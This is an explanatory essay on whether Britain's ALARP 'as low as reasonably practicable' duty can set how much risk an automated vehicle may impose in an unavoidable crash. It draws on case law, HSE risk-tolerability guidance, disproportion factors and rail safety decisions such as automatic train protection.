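# Can the ALARP principle specify how much risk an automated vehicle may impose on others in an unavoidable crash?

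## What ALARP asks, and what an unavoidable-crash decision is

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle that drives itself for at least part of a journey without a human monitoring it. Suppose one is carrying a passenger down a street when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, too close for the car to stop. The car can brake in its lane and probably still hit the pedestrian, though more slowly. Or it can brake and swerve towards a roadside barrier, which gives the pedestrian a better chance but endangers the passenger. Both outcomes are uncertain, because the pedestrian may jump back and the barrier may absorb most of the impact.

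An unavoidable-crash decision is a choice between manoeuvres when every available one carries a high chance of harming someone. British safety law contains a general duty that might govern such decisions, known as ALARP, or "as low as reasonably practicable". It requires people to keep reducing a risk until the sacrifice needed for a further reduction is grossly disproportionate to that reduction. ALARP does not require zero risk, so people may still be harmed after everyone has done what the law requires.

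Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publishes a guide for its own staff called *ALARP "at a glance"*. It describes the core of the duty as weighing a risk against the trouble, time and money needed to control it, which are what an employer usually gives up for safety. In the last second before a crash, spending money can't help, and protecting a pedestrian would mean reducing the passenger's safety. It is far from obvious that a duty built around an employer's sacrifices can guide a trade-off between two people's safety.

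### The terms

Risk, in the sense that engineers and regulators use, is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, gives a simple case. As Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, works it out, a reactor with a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people carries a risk of one expected death. For a moving car both factors depend on the path it takes. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, write this as

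R(u) = p(u) × H(u)

where u is the planned path, p the probability of a collision on that path and H the harm if the collision happens. In the emergency above, swerving mainly lowers p for the pedestrian, while braking lowers H even if the car hits the pedestrian anyway, because a slower impact injures less. A product of this kind throws information away. A likely bruise and an unlikely death can come out at the same number, and most people would not treat them alike.

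Residual risk is the risk that remains after all adopted safety measures are in place. An unavoidable crash occurs when this risk is realised. For example, a car with good brakes and sensors may still hit a pedestrian who steps out in front of it. HSE tells its staff to expect this, because a hazard will sometimes cause harm even when the duty-holder has reduced the risk as far as ALARP requires. A crash alone therefore does not prove that someone breached the duty.

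Individual risk is the yearly chance that a hazard kills one particular or representative person. Regulators usually use a representative person. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the fullest account of how the regulator makes decisions, describes inventing hypothetical people with a fixed relation to the hazard, such as a child who never leaves the house nearest to a nuclear plant. For automated vehicles, such a person might be a pedestrian who crosses the same busy road every day. Collective risk is the total expected harm to everyone exposed, like the one expected death from Goodall's reactor. (HSE also uses "societal risk" in a narrower sense, for the risk of many deaths in a single event.) A new design can lower collective risk and still raise the daily pedestrian's individual risk, if it reduces the risk to other people by a larger total amount.

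The duty-holder is the person or organisation that the law requires to control a risk and to justify having done so. HSE treats it as a fundamental principle that those who create risks through their work are responsible for protecting workers and the public from those risks. Who the duty-holder is for a car with no driver depends on the law on automated vehicles.

A risk transfer is a change that lowers one person's risk by raising another's. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a since-withdrawn note for inspectors of major hazards, gives the example of a site that stops storing a dangerous substance in bulk and keeps it in drums instead. The neighbours are safer, but the workers who have to change the drums are less safe. The swerve towards the barrier also transfers risk, but it happens in a moment, and the chance of injury is much higher for both the people it protects and the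 people it endangers.

### Three levels of decision

Decisions about the risk from an automated vehicle are made at three levels. A public authority sets limits, for instance on how much risk a vehicle may add to the roads. A manufacturer designs a driving policy, the rules or trained model the vehicle uses to choose its manoeuvres in all situations. The vehicle selects a manoeuvre, in an emergency within a fraction of a second. The question is at which of these levels ALARP can specify how much risk the vehicle may impose.

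Safety law already treats public authorities and firms differently. HSE generally sets objectives and leaves duty-holders considerable choice of measures, and it allows public bodies to weigh matters that a firm need not. In HSE's example, a railway company raises its fares, and some passengers may then switch to cars, which are more dangerous than trains. The company does not have to count the extra deaths, because it has no control over how people choose to travel, but the government may properly count them. Advice to public authorities on automated vehicles has been similarly broad. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy et al., 2020) gave the European Commission recommendations on fairness and responsibility as well as road safety.

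The line between the manufacturer and the vehicle is harder to draw. A human driver in an emergency acts on instinct. An automated vehicle, as Goodall points out, instead follows logic encoded in software, which programmers may have written years before the crash. The manufacturer therefore bears all, or nearly all, of the responsibility for the decision. But the software applies the policy with information the engineers did not have. They wrote it for pedestrians in general, without knowing which pedestrian would be in front of the car or which passenger would be inside it.

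This difference matters for any method that puts a price on safety. Goodall warns that the official monetary value of preventing a death is meant for ranking safety improvements against anticipated deaths, and that it fits badly where death is fairly certain. People don't use it, for example, to decide whether to rescue trapped miners. Goodall suggests that the value of a life should rise steeply as its loss becomes more likely. Such a rule would greatly change the calculation in an emergency while leaving routine design decisions much as they are.

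ALARP and an unavoidable-crash decision also differ in practice. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with large stocks of dangerous chemicals and now withdrawn, reduced an ALARP demonstration to two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" A manufacturer can answer the first by listing measures such as better sensors, lower speeds and wider margins, and the second by defending each omission to an inspector. A car a few metres from a pedestrian can choose only among the manoeuvres that are still physically possible, all of which endanger somebody.

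### From trolley problems to the ethics of risk

Early debate about such crashes often centred on the trolley problem, according to *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025). The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the problem in 1967. In the familiar version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one. Writers on automated vehicles put the car's software in the bystander's place. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019), the philosopher Geoff Keeling lists what these cases have in common: the vehicle must choose between two actions, it knows what each will lead to, each divides benefits and burdens among at least two parties, and it cannot satisfy all of them.

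Real emergencies do not meet most of these conditions. A car can take any of a continuous range of paths, and the best may lie between the extremes. In Goodall's version of the street scene, where a child runs out in front of a tunnel entrance, the car might swerve as far as it can without hitting the wall, in case the child moves just far enough to live. The trolley problem does not allow this option. The outcomes are also uncertain. The car may estimate a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear. The severity of a crash depends on facts the car cannot detect, such as the age of the people involved. A 70-year-old is about three times as likely as a 20-year-old to die in a crash. Trolley cases also usually leave out how the danger arose, though many people would think it relevant that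 the pedestrian crossed against a red light.

Some critics go further and deny that the dilemma will occur at all. As Keeling reports it, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car travelling slowly enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to face the dilemma, while a car travelling fast enough to face it is unlikely to have the control to choose. Geisslinger and colleagues describe a paper in which Davnall argues that, because of the way tyres grip, braking in a straight line is always the least risky option in a trolley-style dilemma. They reply that this stops being true when the obstacles are at different distances, because swerving towards a barrier that is further away than the pedestrian may give the car more room to slow down. Both arguments probably reduce the number of unavoidable-crash decisions, but neither reduces it to zero.

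Researchers turned to the ethics of risk, the study of how people ought to act when outcomes are uncertain, mainly because of the point about certainty. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, whom Keeling quotes, call reasoning about risks "categorically different from reasoning about known facts and certain outcomes". Geisslinger and colleagues build on this idea, arguing that an automated vehicle implicitly decides who faces the greater risk of being sacrificed, rather than choosing whom to sacrifice. They also value the approach because a rule about risk applies throughout the journey, whereas a rule for dilemmas is useless until the car has recognised that it is in one, which it often cannot predict.

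Keeling disagrees with part of this, arguing that a trolley case can isolate something that matters morally even if no car ever meets one, just as the ideal gas law helps predict how real gases behave although it describes gases that do not exist. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. The car can brake, in which case the motorcyclist will kill several pedestrians, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person and saving the rest. If only harm counted, the car would have to accelerate, and hardly anyone believes that. Keeling concludes that it matters whether a vehicle does harm or merely allows it, and that probabilities do not remove this difference but only add the problem of how to weigh outcomes that may not happen.

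The argument, though limited, seems right, and it is relevant to ALARP because multiplying probability by harm does not distinguish between hitting someone and failing to save them. Goodall makes a similar point with two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. A car that must hit one of them and minimises total harm will always hit the rider with the helmet, which punishes the more careful rider. Anyone who applies a risk-based test to an emergency has to decide separately whether such distinctions count.

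### Risk in ordinary traffic

Work on the ethics of risk also extended the subject beyond emergencies. Geisslinger and colleagues describe an automated car driving between a cyclist and a truck. If the car moves closer to the cyclist, the cyclist's risk goes up, since a collision would injure the cyclist far more than anyone in the car. If it moves closer to the truck, its occupants bear more of the risk. The car must take some lateral position, and each one divides the risk differently.

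Goodall discusses a Google patent in which a car travels in the middle lane of a motorway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. The car moves slightly away from the truck, towards the small car, to reduce the overall danger. Goodall reasons that over millions of miles, truck drivers should then have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, who will not have been asked for their consent. The effect would not be noticeable in a single journey. But a driving policy repeats the same bias in every vehicle that runs it, whereas human drivers' habits vary from day to day and from person to person.

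Vehicle design has shifted risk like this before. Bull bars, the metal frames that some owners fit to the front of a car, raise the danger to vulnerable road users such as pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and the European Union prohibited them for that reason. A bias of a few centimetres in lane position is much harder for a regulator to find than a bull bar, and a manufacturer has a commercial motive to favour the people who buy its cars. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) also reports that the risk other road users face generally differs from the risk the automated vehicle computes for itself, so a path that is safe for the car may not account for the safety of the people around it.

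How much risk passengers should accept for the sake of others is an open question, and the way researchers ask it affects people's answers. In an earlier survey cited by Geisslinger and colleagues, most people judged it moral for a car to save the greater number but preferred to ride in one that would protect them at all costs. Krügel asked about risks instead of certain deaths and found participants willing to take some risk for the benefit of other road users. This would fit the view that trolley-style questions exaggerate the conflict, though the participants did not have to bear the risk they said they would accept. *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* (Goodall, 2014) had already asked when a vehicle should expose its passengers to a small risk to spare others an equal or greater one.

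Ordinary driving also determines which emergencies arise. In the framework of Geisslinger and colleagues, a path close to an area hidden from the sensors carries a slightly higher collision probability, because someone may be standing there, and that may be a reason to slow down. If the car in the opening example had passed the parked van more slowly, it might have stopped in time. The passenger would have lost a few seconds, which is the kind of sacrifice ALARP was made to weigh.

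## How the gross-disproportion test works

The phrase "reasonably practicable" took its modern legal meaning from a case about a death in a coal mine. Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery in South Wales, was walking along an underground roadway when a large amount of material fell from its side and killed him. The side was hard fireclay, without timber or lining, and it concealed a "glassy slant", here a fossilised tree whose slippery surface did not bind to the material around it. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. An owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that avoiding the breach had not been reasonably practicable.

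In Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), the mine's owner argued that the roadway's side had been strong and that nothing had pointed to a defect. It said that if it had to support this roadway, it would have to support every roadway in every mine, which would cost too much. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument. The Board had to shore up only the roadways that needed it, and it had never tried to find out which those were.

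Lord Justice Asquith described the comparison the Board should have made, and HSE still uses his words as its definition. The owner weighs the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". If the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, the owner has a defence. Asquith added that the owner must make this comparison before the accident. A manufacturer can easily meet that condition, since it has months to compare designs. It is much less clear that a comparison made by software half a second before an impact would count.

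In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, an organisation adopts a measure if its benefits exceed its costs. ALARP is deliberately stricter, and the organisation must adopt the measure unless its costs grossly exceed its benefits. HSE gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly not. Most real decisions fall between these extremes.

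### The duty and the burden of proof

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 applied the same qualification to workplaces generally. Section 2(1) requires employers to protect the health, safety and welfare of their staff at work, so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 3(1) requires them, with the same qualification, to run their businesses without exposing other people to health or safety risks. If the Act applies to a company running automated vehicles, section 3 would protect pedestrians, other drivers and passengers.

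Both sections prescribe a result and leave the means to the employer. In R v Chargot (2008), in a passage the UK Supreme Court later quoted, Lord Hope said that an employer who does not achieve the result is in breach unless it can show that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The burden of proof is therefore on the employer. He also limited the duty to material risks, excluding trivial or fanciful ones. The burden of proof probably decides few cases in court. It matters more beforehand, because an employer that may have to justify leaving out a safety measure needs a record of its reasons.

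The question of how strict the test is arose again in the UK Supreme Court case *Baker (Respondent) v Quantum Clothing Group Limited (Appellants) and others* (2011). Mrs Baker worked in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory from 1971 to 2001. Until 1989 she worked in noise of 85 to 90 decibels, which damaged her hearing. A 1972 government code of practice had recommended a limit of 90 decibels. She sued in negligence and under section 29(1) of the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to keep workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable.

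The Court of Appeal found in her favour. Lady Justice Smith reasoned that an employer who has identified a risk must eliminate it if that is practicable, unless the cost and difficulty substantially outweigh the risk. On this view, an official body's judgment that the risk was acceptable made no difference. The Supreme Court disagreed by three votes to two. Lord Mance, who gave the lead judgment, held that safety is relative to the knowledge and standards of the time, which also bear on what is reasonably practicable. An average employer who followed the code was therefore not in breach before 1990.

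Lord Mance went further and rejected the idea that a duty-holder must show "at least a substantial disproportion", calling it "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that requires only that the employer do all that is reasonably practicable. This remark probably does not overturn Edwards, although read literally it would undermine it. Lord Mance accepted that reasonable practicability did not strictly arise, since he had already found the workplace safe by the standards of its day. Lord Dyson expressly adopted the two paragraphs before the remark but not the remark itself, and he quoted Edwards as the classic account of the test. Lord Saville, the third member of the majority, simply agreed with both. HSE still tells its inspectors to apply gross disproportion.

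Lord Mance relied on Marshall v Gotham (1954), which had similar facts to Edwards but the opposite result. A mine roof fell because of a rare geological flaw that nobody knew how to detect, and the House of Lords excused the owner for not propping it. Lord Reid held that an owner must take a practicable precaution unless that would be unreasonable in the whole circumstances. His reasons against requiring props were that the danger was very rare and that props would have been troublesome and expensive, would have given incomplete protection, and might have made the miners feel safer than they were. Lord Keith doubted that the proportion between risk and sacrifice could settle such a case on its own. The ratio of costs to benefits is therefore evidence of what is reasonably practicable, but a court may also consider other things.

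In Baker, the court held two employers, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, potentially liable from 1985, five years before the average employer, because they had concluded by early 1983 that noise below the official limit would harm some workers. The same reasoning bears on automated vehicles, because their manufacturers can gather far more data about near misses than a regulator has. A manufacturer that learned from its own records that its cars passed too close to cyclists could hardly defend itself by citing an official standard that did not address the problem.

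The dissenting judges thought that all the employers should have acted sooner. The code had warned that noise below 90 decibels would damage some people's hearing, and the trial judge had found that cost did not justify withholding ear protection. Lord Kerr objected that the law should not deny protection to a minority "simply because they are a minority". The majority disagreed with him on the facts, but his objection applies to any standard built around the average person. A margin that is adequate for most pedestrians may be too small for a child or someone who walks slowly.

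### The three regions of risk

The comparison in Edwards sets no upper limit on risk, so an owner could in principle defend leaving a very high risk alone if reducing it were extremely expensive. HSE deals with this by assessing how high the risk is before considering the cost of reducing it.

The scheme began with nuclear power. After chairing the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the levels of risk that people should have to tolerate. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) divided risks into three groups: those so great that society should refuse them altogether, those so small that no further precaution is necessary, and those in between, which the duty-holder must make as low as reasonably practicable. A tolerable risk is one that people are willing to live with for the sake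 of some benefit, while expecting someone to keep it under review and reduce it further where possible. This differs from an acceptable risk, which people are content to take more or less as it is.

In 2001 HSE gave the boundaries between these regions as yearly chances of death for an individual.

| Region | Workers | Members of the public | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop the activity, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
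| Tolerable if ALARP | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until the next measure would be grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, though the legal duty continues |

The upper limit is stricter for the public because other people impose the risk on them "in the wider interest of society". For comparison, the average person in Britain had a 1 in 16,800 chance of dying in a road accident in 1999, which is fairly close to the top of the tolerable region. However, that figure covers all road traffic and averages people who are rarely near a road with people who cycle to work every day.

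These figures are guidance, not law. Sections 2 and 3 of the 1974 Act contain no numbers, and HSE describes its boundaries as guidelines for people to interpret with common sense. A risk below a boundary does not by itself prove compliance, and even in the lowest region a duty-holder must still take any measure that is reasonably practicable. Parliament or ministers can make a limit binding. In 2001, for example, regulations forbade employers to expose workers to certain dangerous substances above a set maximum and required them to keep exposure as far below that maximum as was reasonably practicable.

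HSE says that its upper limits "rarely bite" because it derived them from the activities that are hardest to control, and most industries do much better. Public concern also often leads to action well before a risk reaches those limits. In the late 1990s, British gas supplies killed about one person in 1.5 million each year. That risk is below the broadly acceptable boundary, yet HSE still took firm enforcement action against landlords who skipped safety checks.

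There is both a limit and a cost comparison because each makes up for a weakness in the other. HSE calls the limit an equity-based criterion because it starts from the idea that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. The cost comparison is a utility-based criterion, and by itself it doesn't cap the risk that one person may have to bear. A test of total costs and benefits could approve a new driving policy that lowered collective risk but greatly endangered a pedestrian who crosses the same busy road every day. A limit on individual risk could still rule that policy out.

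HSE allows an activity to enter the unacceptable region for a short time if there is good reason, and gives the example of the emergency services saving life. This is the closest the general guidance comes to a sudden emergency on the road. But the example concerns trained people who go into danger to rescue someone, so it gives little help with a machine that has to choose whom to endanger.

### Good practice before calculation

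In most cases a duty-holder doesn't have to calculate anything. HSE first compares the controls in place with recognised good practice, meaning standards that it has judged to satisfy the law when properly applied to the right kind of case. It finds good practice in legislation, approved codes of practice and government guidance, and may also accept published technical standards or guidance agreed by an industry body. A duty-holder may use other measures if it can show that they control the risk at least as well.

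Good practice applies however small the exposure. If it requires a guard on a machine, the guard must be there even if someone uses the machine for only a few minutes. The working assumption is that those who agreed the standard have already weighed the costs against the risks. For the same reason, one company's stricter controls do not set the standard for others. The company may have adopted them for reasons of its own, and HSE tells inspectors not to enforce them elsewhere until it has evaluated them and recognised them as good practice.

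New technology is more difficult because there may be no relevant good practice to follow. HSE advises duty-holders to follow existing practice as far as it goes and then look for further measures that would reduce the risk. The presumption is in favour of any further measure, and the duty-holder must compare its cost with the reduction in risk before refusing it. Common sense is often enough for this. If a software change costs little and makes a car slow down near parked vans, the manufacturer should make it without needing a detailed calculation, provided it does not create another danger.

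Formal cost-benefit analysis is for the remaining cases, typically high hazards or new technologies where the answer is unclear. It puts a money value on both the sacrifice and the reduction in risk. HSE insists that such an analysis cannot be the only argument for an ALARP decision, and that nobody may use it to undermine existing standards. A manufacturer could not use its own calculation to justify leaving out a braking system that good practice already required.

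A duty-holder may count as costs what it must spend on installing, running and maintaining a measure, as well as any output it loses as a direct result. It must subtract savings such as lower repair bills, and it may not count the extra price of a "deluxe" version where a standard one would do as well. HSE also excludes the duty-holder's ability to pay, so a start-up with little cash faces the same test as a large carmaker.

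### The disproportion factor

To compare costs with deaths, the analyst needs the value of preventing a fatality, the sum that official appraisals assign to one expected death avoided. HSE took its figure from the transport department's appraisals of road safety schemes, which used about £1 million in 2001. This means that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, not that a particular life is worth £1 million. If 100,000 people each paid £10, they would together spend £1 million and could expect one fewer death.

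The disproportion factor is the number by which cost must exceed the money value of the safety benefit before a duty-holder may refuse a measure. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's view circulated by Britain's pipeline operators, gives the rule as a ratio. If the only benefit is fewer deaths, the duty-holder may refuse the measure only if

cost / (deaths prevented × value of preventing a fatality) > disproportion factor

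Suppose a company could fit its whole fleet with sensors that detect pedestrians in the dark. The sensors would cost £30 million and prevent five deaths over the life of the fleet. At a rounded value of £2 million for each death prevented, the benefit is £10 million, so the cost is three times the benefit. If the disproportion factor is 2, the cost is grossly disproportionate and the company may leave the sensors out, but if the factor is 10, it must fit them.

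Regulators have suggested factors across that range. HSE's best-known figures, which it traces to its own submission to the Sizewell B inquiry, are up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. UKOPA's checklist gives only a lower limit of 1. In its withdrawn guidance for chemical sites, HSE said that a factor below 1 would imply a bias against safety, and that the factor should rise as the risk approaches the unacceptable region, where cost is almost no excuse. It mentioned 10 as a possible maximum but said it was still unclear how the factor should rise between the two ends. Inspectors could also apply a higher factor where children, elderly people or hospital patients were nearby.

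There is no fixed factor for gross disproportion. HSE has no formula for it and says the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to consider. In the sensor example, with a factor of 2, the company would have to fit the sensors only if they prevented at least 7.5 expected deaths, but with a factor of 10 the threshold would fall to 1.5. Between those figures, whether the company must fit the sensors depends on which factor is used, so even an engineer with a perfect estimate of the deaths prevented could not tell what the law required.

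The value of preventing a fatality also matters, though less. The figure in HSE's guidance had risen to about £1.65 million by 2008, and prices in Britain have since gone up by half or more, so an equivalent figure today would be roughly £2.5 million. That makes the £2 million in the example rather low. At £2.5 million the ratio falls to 2.4, which is still above a factor of 2 and below a factor of 10. But under the factor of 3 suggested for workers, the company would be excused at the 2008 figure, where the ratio is about 3.6, and would have to fit the sensors at £2.5 million.

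HSE expects duty-holders to test their analyses by varying the inputs in this way, especially when they want to show that a measure is not reasonably practicable. They must also allow for timing, since a company pays for sensors now but the sensors prevent deaths over many years. HSE's guidance discounts future costs at 3.5% a year but future safety benefits at an effective rate of 1.5%, because people value safety more as they become richer. The lower rate for benefits makes a measure noticeably easier to justify over the life of a long-lived fleet.

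The ratio does not depend on who the five people are, and would still be 3 if they were all pedestrians or all passengers. The calculation also assumes that the company pays in money, so a factor designed to make companies spend generously may not suit a measure that protects pedestrians by endangering passengers or the drivers behind.

### Vagueness and adaptation

Critics of the test most often complain that nobody can know in advance what it requires. HSE concedes much of this, telling its own staff that "there is no simple formula for computing what is ALARP". The vagueness matters because breach of the duty is a crime, and because honest experts can disagree about whether a machine is safe. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, written with the nuclear industry and its regulators, acknowledges that uncertainty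 can also add cost and delay to projects. NERA Economic Consulting's *Economic impact of ONR regulation*, a report on Britain's nuclear regulator, lists refining the guidance on gross disproportion alongside improving the regulator's knowledge of what its decisions cost.

Defenders of the test reply that a fixed rule would soon be out of date. The duty depends on what is reasonably practicable, so it becomes more demanding as sensors get cheaper and knowledge improves, without new legislation. The noise limits in Baker show how much a standard can change. A factory that kept to 90 decibels met the accepted standard in the 1970s, but since 2005 employers have had to make ear protectors available on request at 80 decibels and ensure that workers wear them at 85.

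HSE expects duty-holders to review new controls from time to time and adopt them unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. It accepts that bringing older equipment up to modern standards may not be reasonably practicable. If the price of the sensors in the example fell from £30 million to £15 million, the ratio of cost to benefit would drop to 1.5, and a company using a factor of 2 could no longer refuse to fit them. It might still be justified in leaving them off its oldest cars if those cars had only a year of service left and the sensors would prevent very few deaths in that time.

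This is a good reply when an inspector and a manufacturer can disagree about the disproportion factor, commission more evidence and revise their views a year later. But driving software that compares a passenger's risk with a pedestrian's needs a number or a rule in advance, and neither the courts nor HSE has supplied one.

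## How rail, aviation and road authorities use ALARP

Transport bodies have no fixed disproportion factor to apply, so they decide in their own ways when a risk is low enough. Britain's railways apply the gross-disproportion test to risks to passengers, staff, people at level crossings and trespassers. Aircraft designers work to fixed probability targets that ignore cost, while airlines use ALARP when operating flights. Highway engineers use ALARP when designing motorways, but the law on overtaking a cyclist places no ALARP duty on the driver.

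### Rail

The main duty-holders on the railway are Network Rail, which manages most of Britain's track, and the companies that run passenger and freight trains. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR) enforces safety law against them. The Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), an industry body, writes guidance that most duty-holders follow, and the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) investigates accidents. RAIB's *Annual Report for 2025* credits much of the railway's improved safety to the independence of regulator, investigator and industry, "with a little bit of inbuilt conflict".

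The Office of Rail and Road (ORR) doesn't set a disproportion factor. Its 2025 review of how the industry applies the test, *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail*, found that few operators had a usual ratio, though Transport for London and ScotRail treat a cost of more than three times the benefit as grossly disproportionate. ORR thinks a larger ratio is right where one event, such as a derailment, could kill many people. It doesn't routinely check individual decisions, but it inspects companies and can take enforcement action against them.

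The rail industry measures harm in "fatalities and weighted injuries". RSSB explains that this measure counts each injury as a fraction of a death, according to its severity. The value of preventing a fatality was £2,467,000 in 2024. Analysts include the benefit to passengers, workers and the public, but leave out benefits unrelated to health and safety.

Companies decide on most safety measures without a cost-benefit calculation. If a measure is cheap or a standard requires it, ORR reports, "it just gets done". When companies do weigh costs, they often choose a cheaper measure. Nexus, which runs the Tyne and Wear Metro, considered re-engineering its escalators but judged the cost grossly disproportionate because most accidents were minor. It instead paid for a safety campaign aimed at people with luggage and people who had been drinking.

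### Automatic train protection

The railway's best-known ALARP decision concerned automatic train protection (ATP), a computer system that stops a train from passing a red signal or going too fast. An inquiry into the 1988 Clapham Junction crash recommended fitting it across the network after trials on two lines, according to Brightmine's *The future for UK train protection systems*. British Rail, the state company that then ran the railway, estimated in 1994 that this would cost about £759 million over 20 years, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1996). The trade magazine StrategicRISK reports that British Rail expected the system to save about 50 lives, at about £14 million each. Appraisals at the time valued saving a life at about £2 million on the railways and £700,000 on the roads.

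The cost was therefore about seven times the benefit on the railway's own valuation. British Rail could refuse the system with a disproportion factor of 2 or 3, but would have had to fit it with a factor of 10. The lower factors were easier to defend because the risk was small. The transport secretary told Parliament that the accidents ATP would prevent caused about 3% of railway deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides (Hansard, 1995).

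British Rail and Railtrack, the new owner of the tracks, both advised that fitting the whole network was not reasonably practicable. The Health and Safety Commission, which then oversaw HSE, agreed, and the transport secretary announced the government's conclusion in March 1995. Hansard (1997) records that the costs "far outweighed the benefits" and that other safety investments would probably save more lives for the money. The second reason fits ALARP less well. A duty-holder cannot refuse a reasonably practicable measure merely because another is better value, although a minister allocating public money may reasonably think that way.

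In October 1999 a Thames Trains driver passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and hit an express train. Both drivers and 29 passengers died. The year before, Thames Trains had decided not to fit the automatic train protection (ATP) equipment on trial along that route. StrategicRISK says a national system would have prevented the crash, but Railway Gazette reported that Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, found the company's decision "reasonable". An ALARP assessment depends on the risks and costs that the duty-holder could have known when making the decision, so a decision can be reasonable even if the rejected equipment would have prevented a later crash.

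Ministers had already put new regulations before Parliament when the crash happened, according to Hansard (2000). The Railway Safety Regulations 1999 required ATP where it was reasonably practicable, and otherwise a cheaper device, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), by the end of 2003. TPWS applies the brakes if a train passes a red signal or approaches one too fast, but in its original form it worked only up to about 75 miles per hour. Even so, the industry expected it to remove more than 80% of the risk that ATP would remove, as a minister reported in Hansard (2002). In assessing TPWS, HSE valued each death prevented at £2.65 million, according to a later answer in Hansard (2002).

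The cheaper system made the better one much harder to justify. If, for example, ATP would save 50 lives for £750 million and TPWS alone would save 40 of them, adding ATP once TPWS is in place saves only ten more, at £75 million each. An inquiry led by Lord Cullen and Professor Uff had recommended full ATP by 2008 on every line where trains exceed 160 km/h, according to Railway Gazette's *Law may impose ETCS in Britain*. A cross-industry report in April 2002 put the cost of an accelerated programme at £75 million per life saved. This matches the example partly by coincidence, since the schemes differed. The report also argued that such a fast programme would increase deaths overall by pushing passengers onto the roads.

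The order in which a company considers its options therefore affects what ALARP requires. A carmaker that first fits a cheap sensor can show that a better one adds little, whereas comparing the two before fitting either might have favoured the better one. Network Rail still faces such decisions. After a collision at Salisbury, RAIB asked it to reconsider changes to existing TPWS equipment. *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (Godfrey and Hines, 2026), an ORR letter to the industry, reports that Network Rail judged these changes not reasonably practicable. Network Rail did accept recommendations on managing trackside vegetation, because their safety benefit outweighed their cost.

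### Level crossings and trespassers

People on a level crossing, like pedestrians near an automated vehicle, face danger from a vehicle that someone else operates. ORR's *Level crossings* puts most of the responsibility for their safety on the infrastructure manager, although road users and local authorities control part of the risk. Excluding suicides, 61 crossing users died in the ten years to March 2023, 34 of them at footpath crossings, where walkers must judge for themselves whether a train is coming.

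ORR wants duty-holders to consider closing a crossing before anything else. It accepts that closure can lead people to use another crossing or to trespass, so the duty-holder has to weigh the risk of the alternative routes. Crossing users can also endanger people on the train. At Ufton Nervet in 2004, a driver deliberately parked on a crossing, and the derailment killed six people on the train as well as the driver of the car.

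Network Rail estimates the risk at each level crossing with a computer model, and a manager then writes an assessment covering local conditions that the model leaves out. Some Network Rail staff told the engineering firm Arup that the company wanted its software to make more decisions about crossings automatically. Arup's *Costs and Benefits of Safety Interventions* (2025), an independent review for ORR and Network Rail, advised against relying on the software alone.

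Arup also found that Network Rail's tool calculated the ratio differently from RSSB's guidance. The two methods were

Network Rail: cost / (safety benefit + savings)

RSSB: (cost − savings) / safety benefit

where the savings are mainly in operation and maintenance. Take a barrier that costs £10 million, saves £3 million in maintenance and brings £2 million of safety benefit. Network Rail's formula gives a ratio of 2 and RSSB's gives 3.5. With a disproportion factor of 3, Network Rail would have to build the barrier under its own formula but could refuse it under RSSB's. In March 2025 the company was about to introduce a new tool closer to the guidance. A small accounting choice can decide the outcome even when everyone agrees on the risk, the price and the factor.

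ORR's *Our approach to ensuring the general public is protected* states that railway companies must take reasonably practicable steps to reduce the risks to trespassers, even though trespassers have broken the law. An average of 44 trespassers a year died on Britain's railways between 2001 and 2011. Companies mainly protect them with fences, signs and work in schools, and ORR expects the public to follow the rules.

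Ireland's main railway company adjusts the value it assigns to a death according to who was responsible. Its base value in 2011 was €2,310,500. Arup reports that the company triples this where the railway has the main duty of care, leaves it unchanged where the railway and the victim share responsibility, and halves it where the victim was acting illegally. A death in the first group therefore counts for about €6.9 million and a trespasser's for about €1.2 million, a ratio of six to one. These multipliers make the effect of fault explicit, but using them in a car's software would give much less weight to someone who crossed a road illegally, including a child who didn't know the rule.

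### Choosing a train's speed in bad weather

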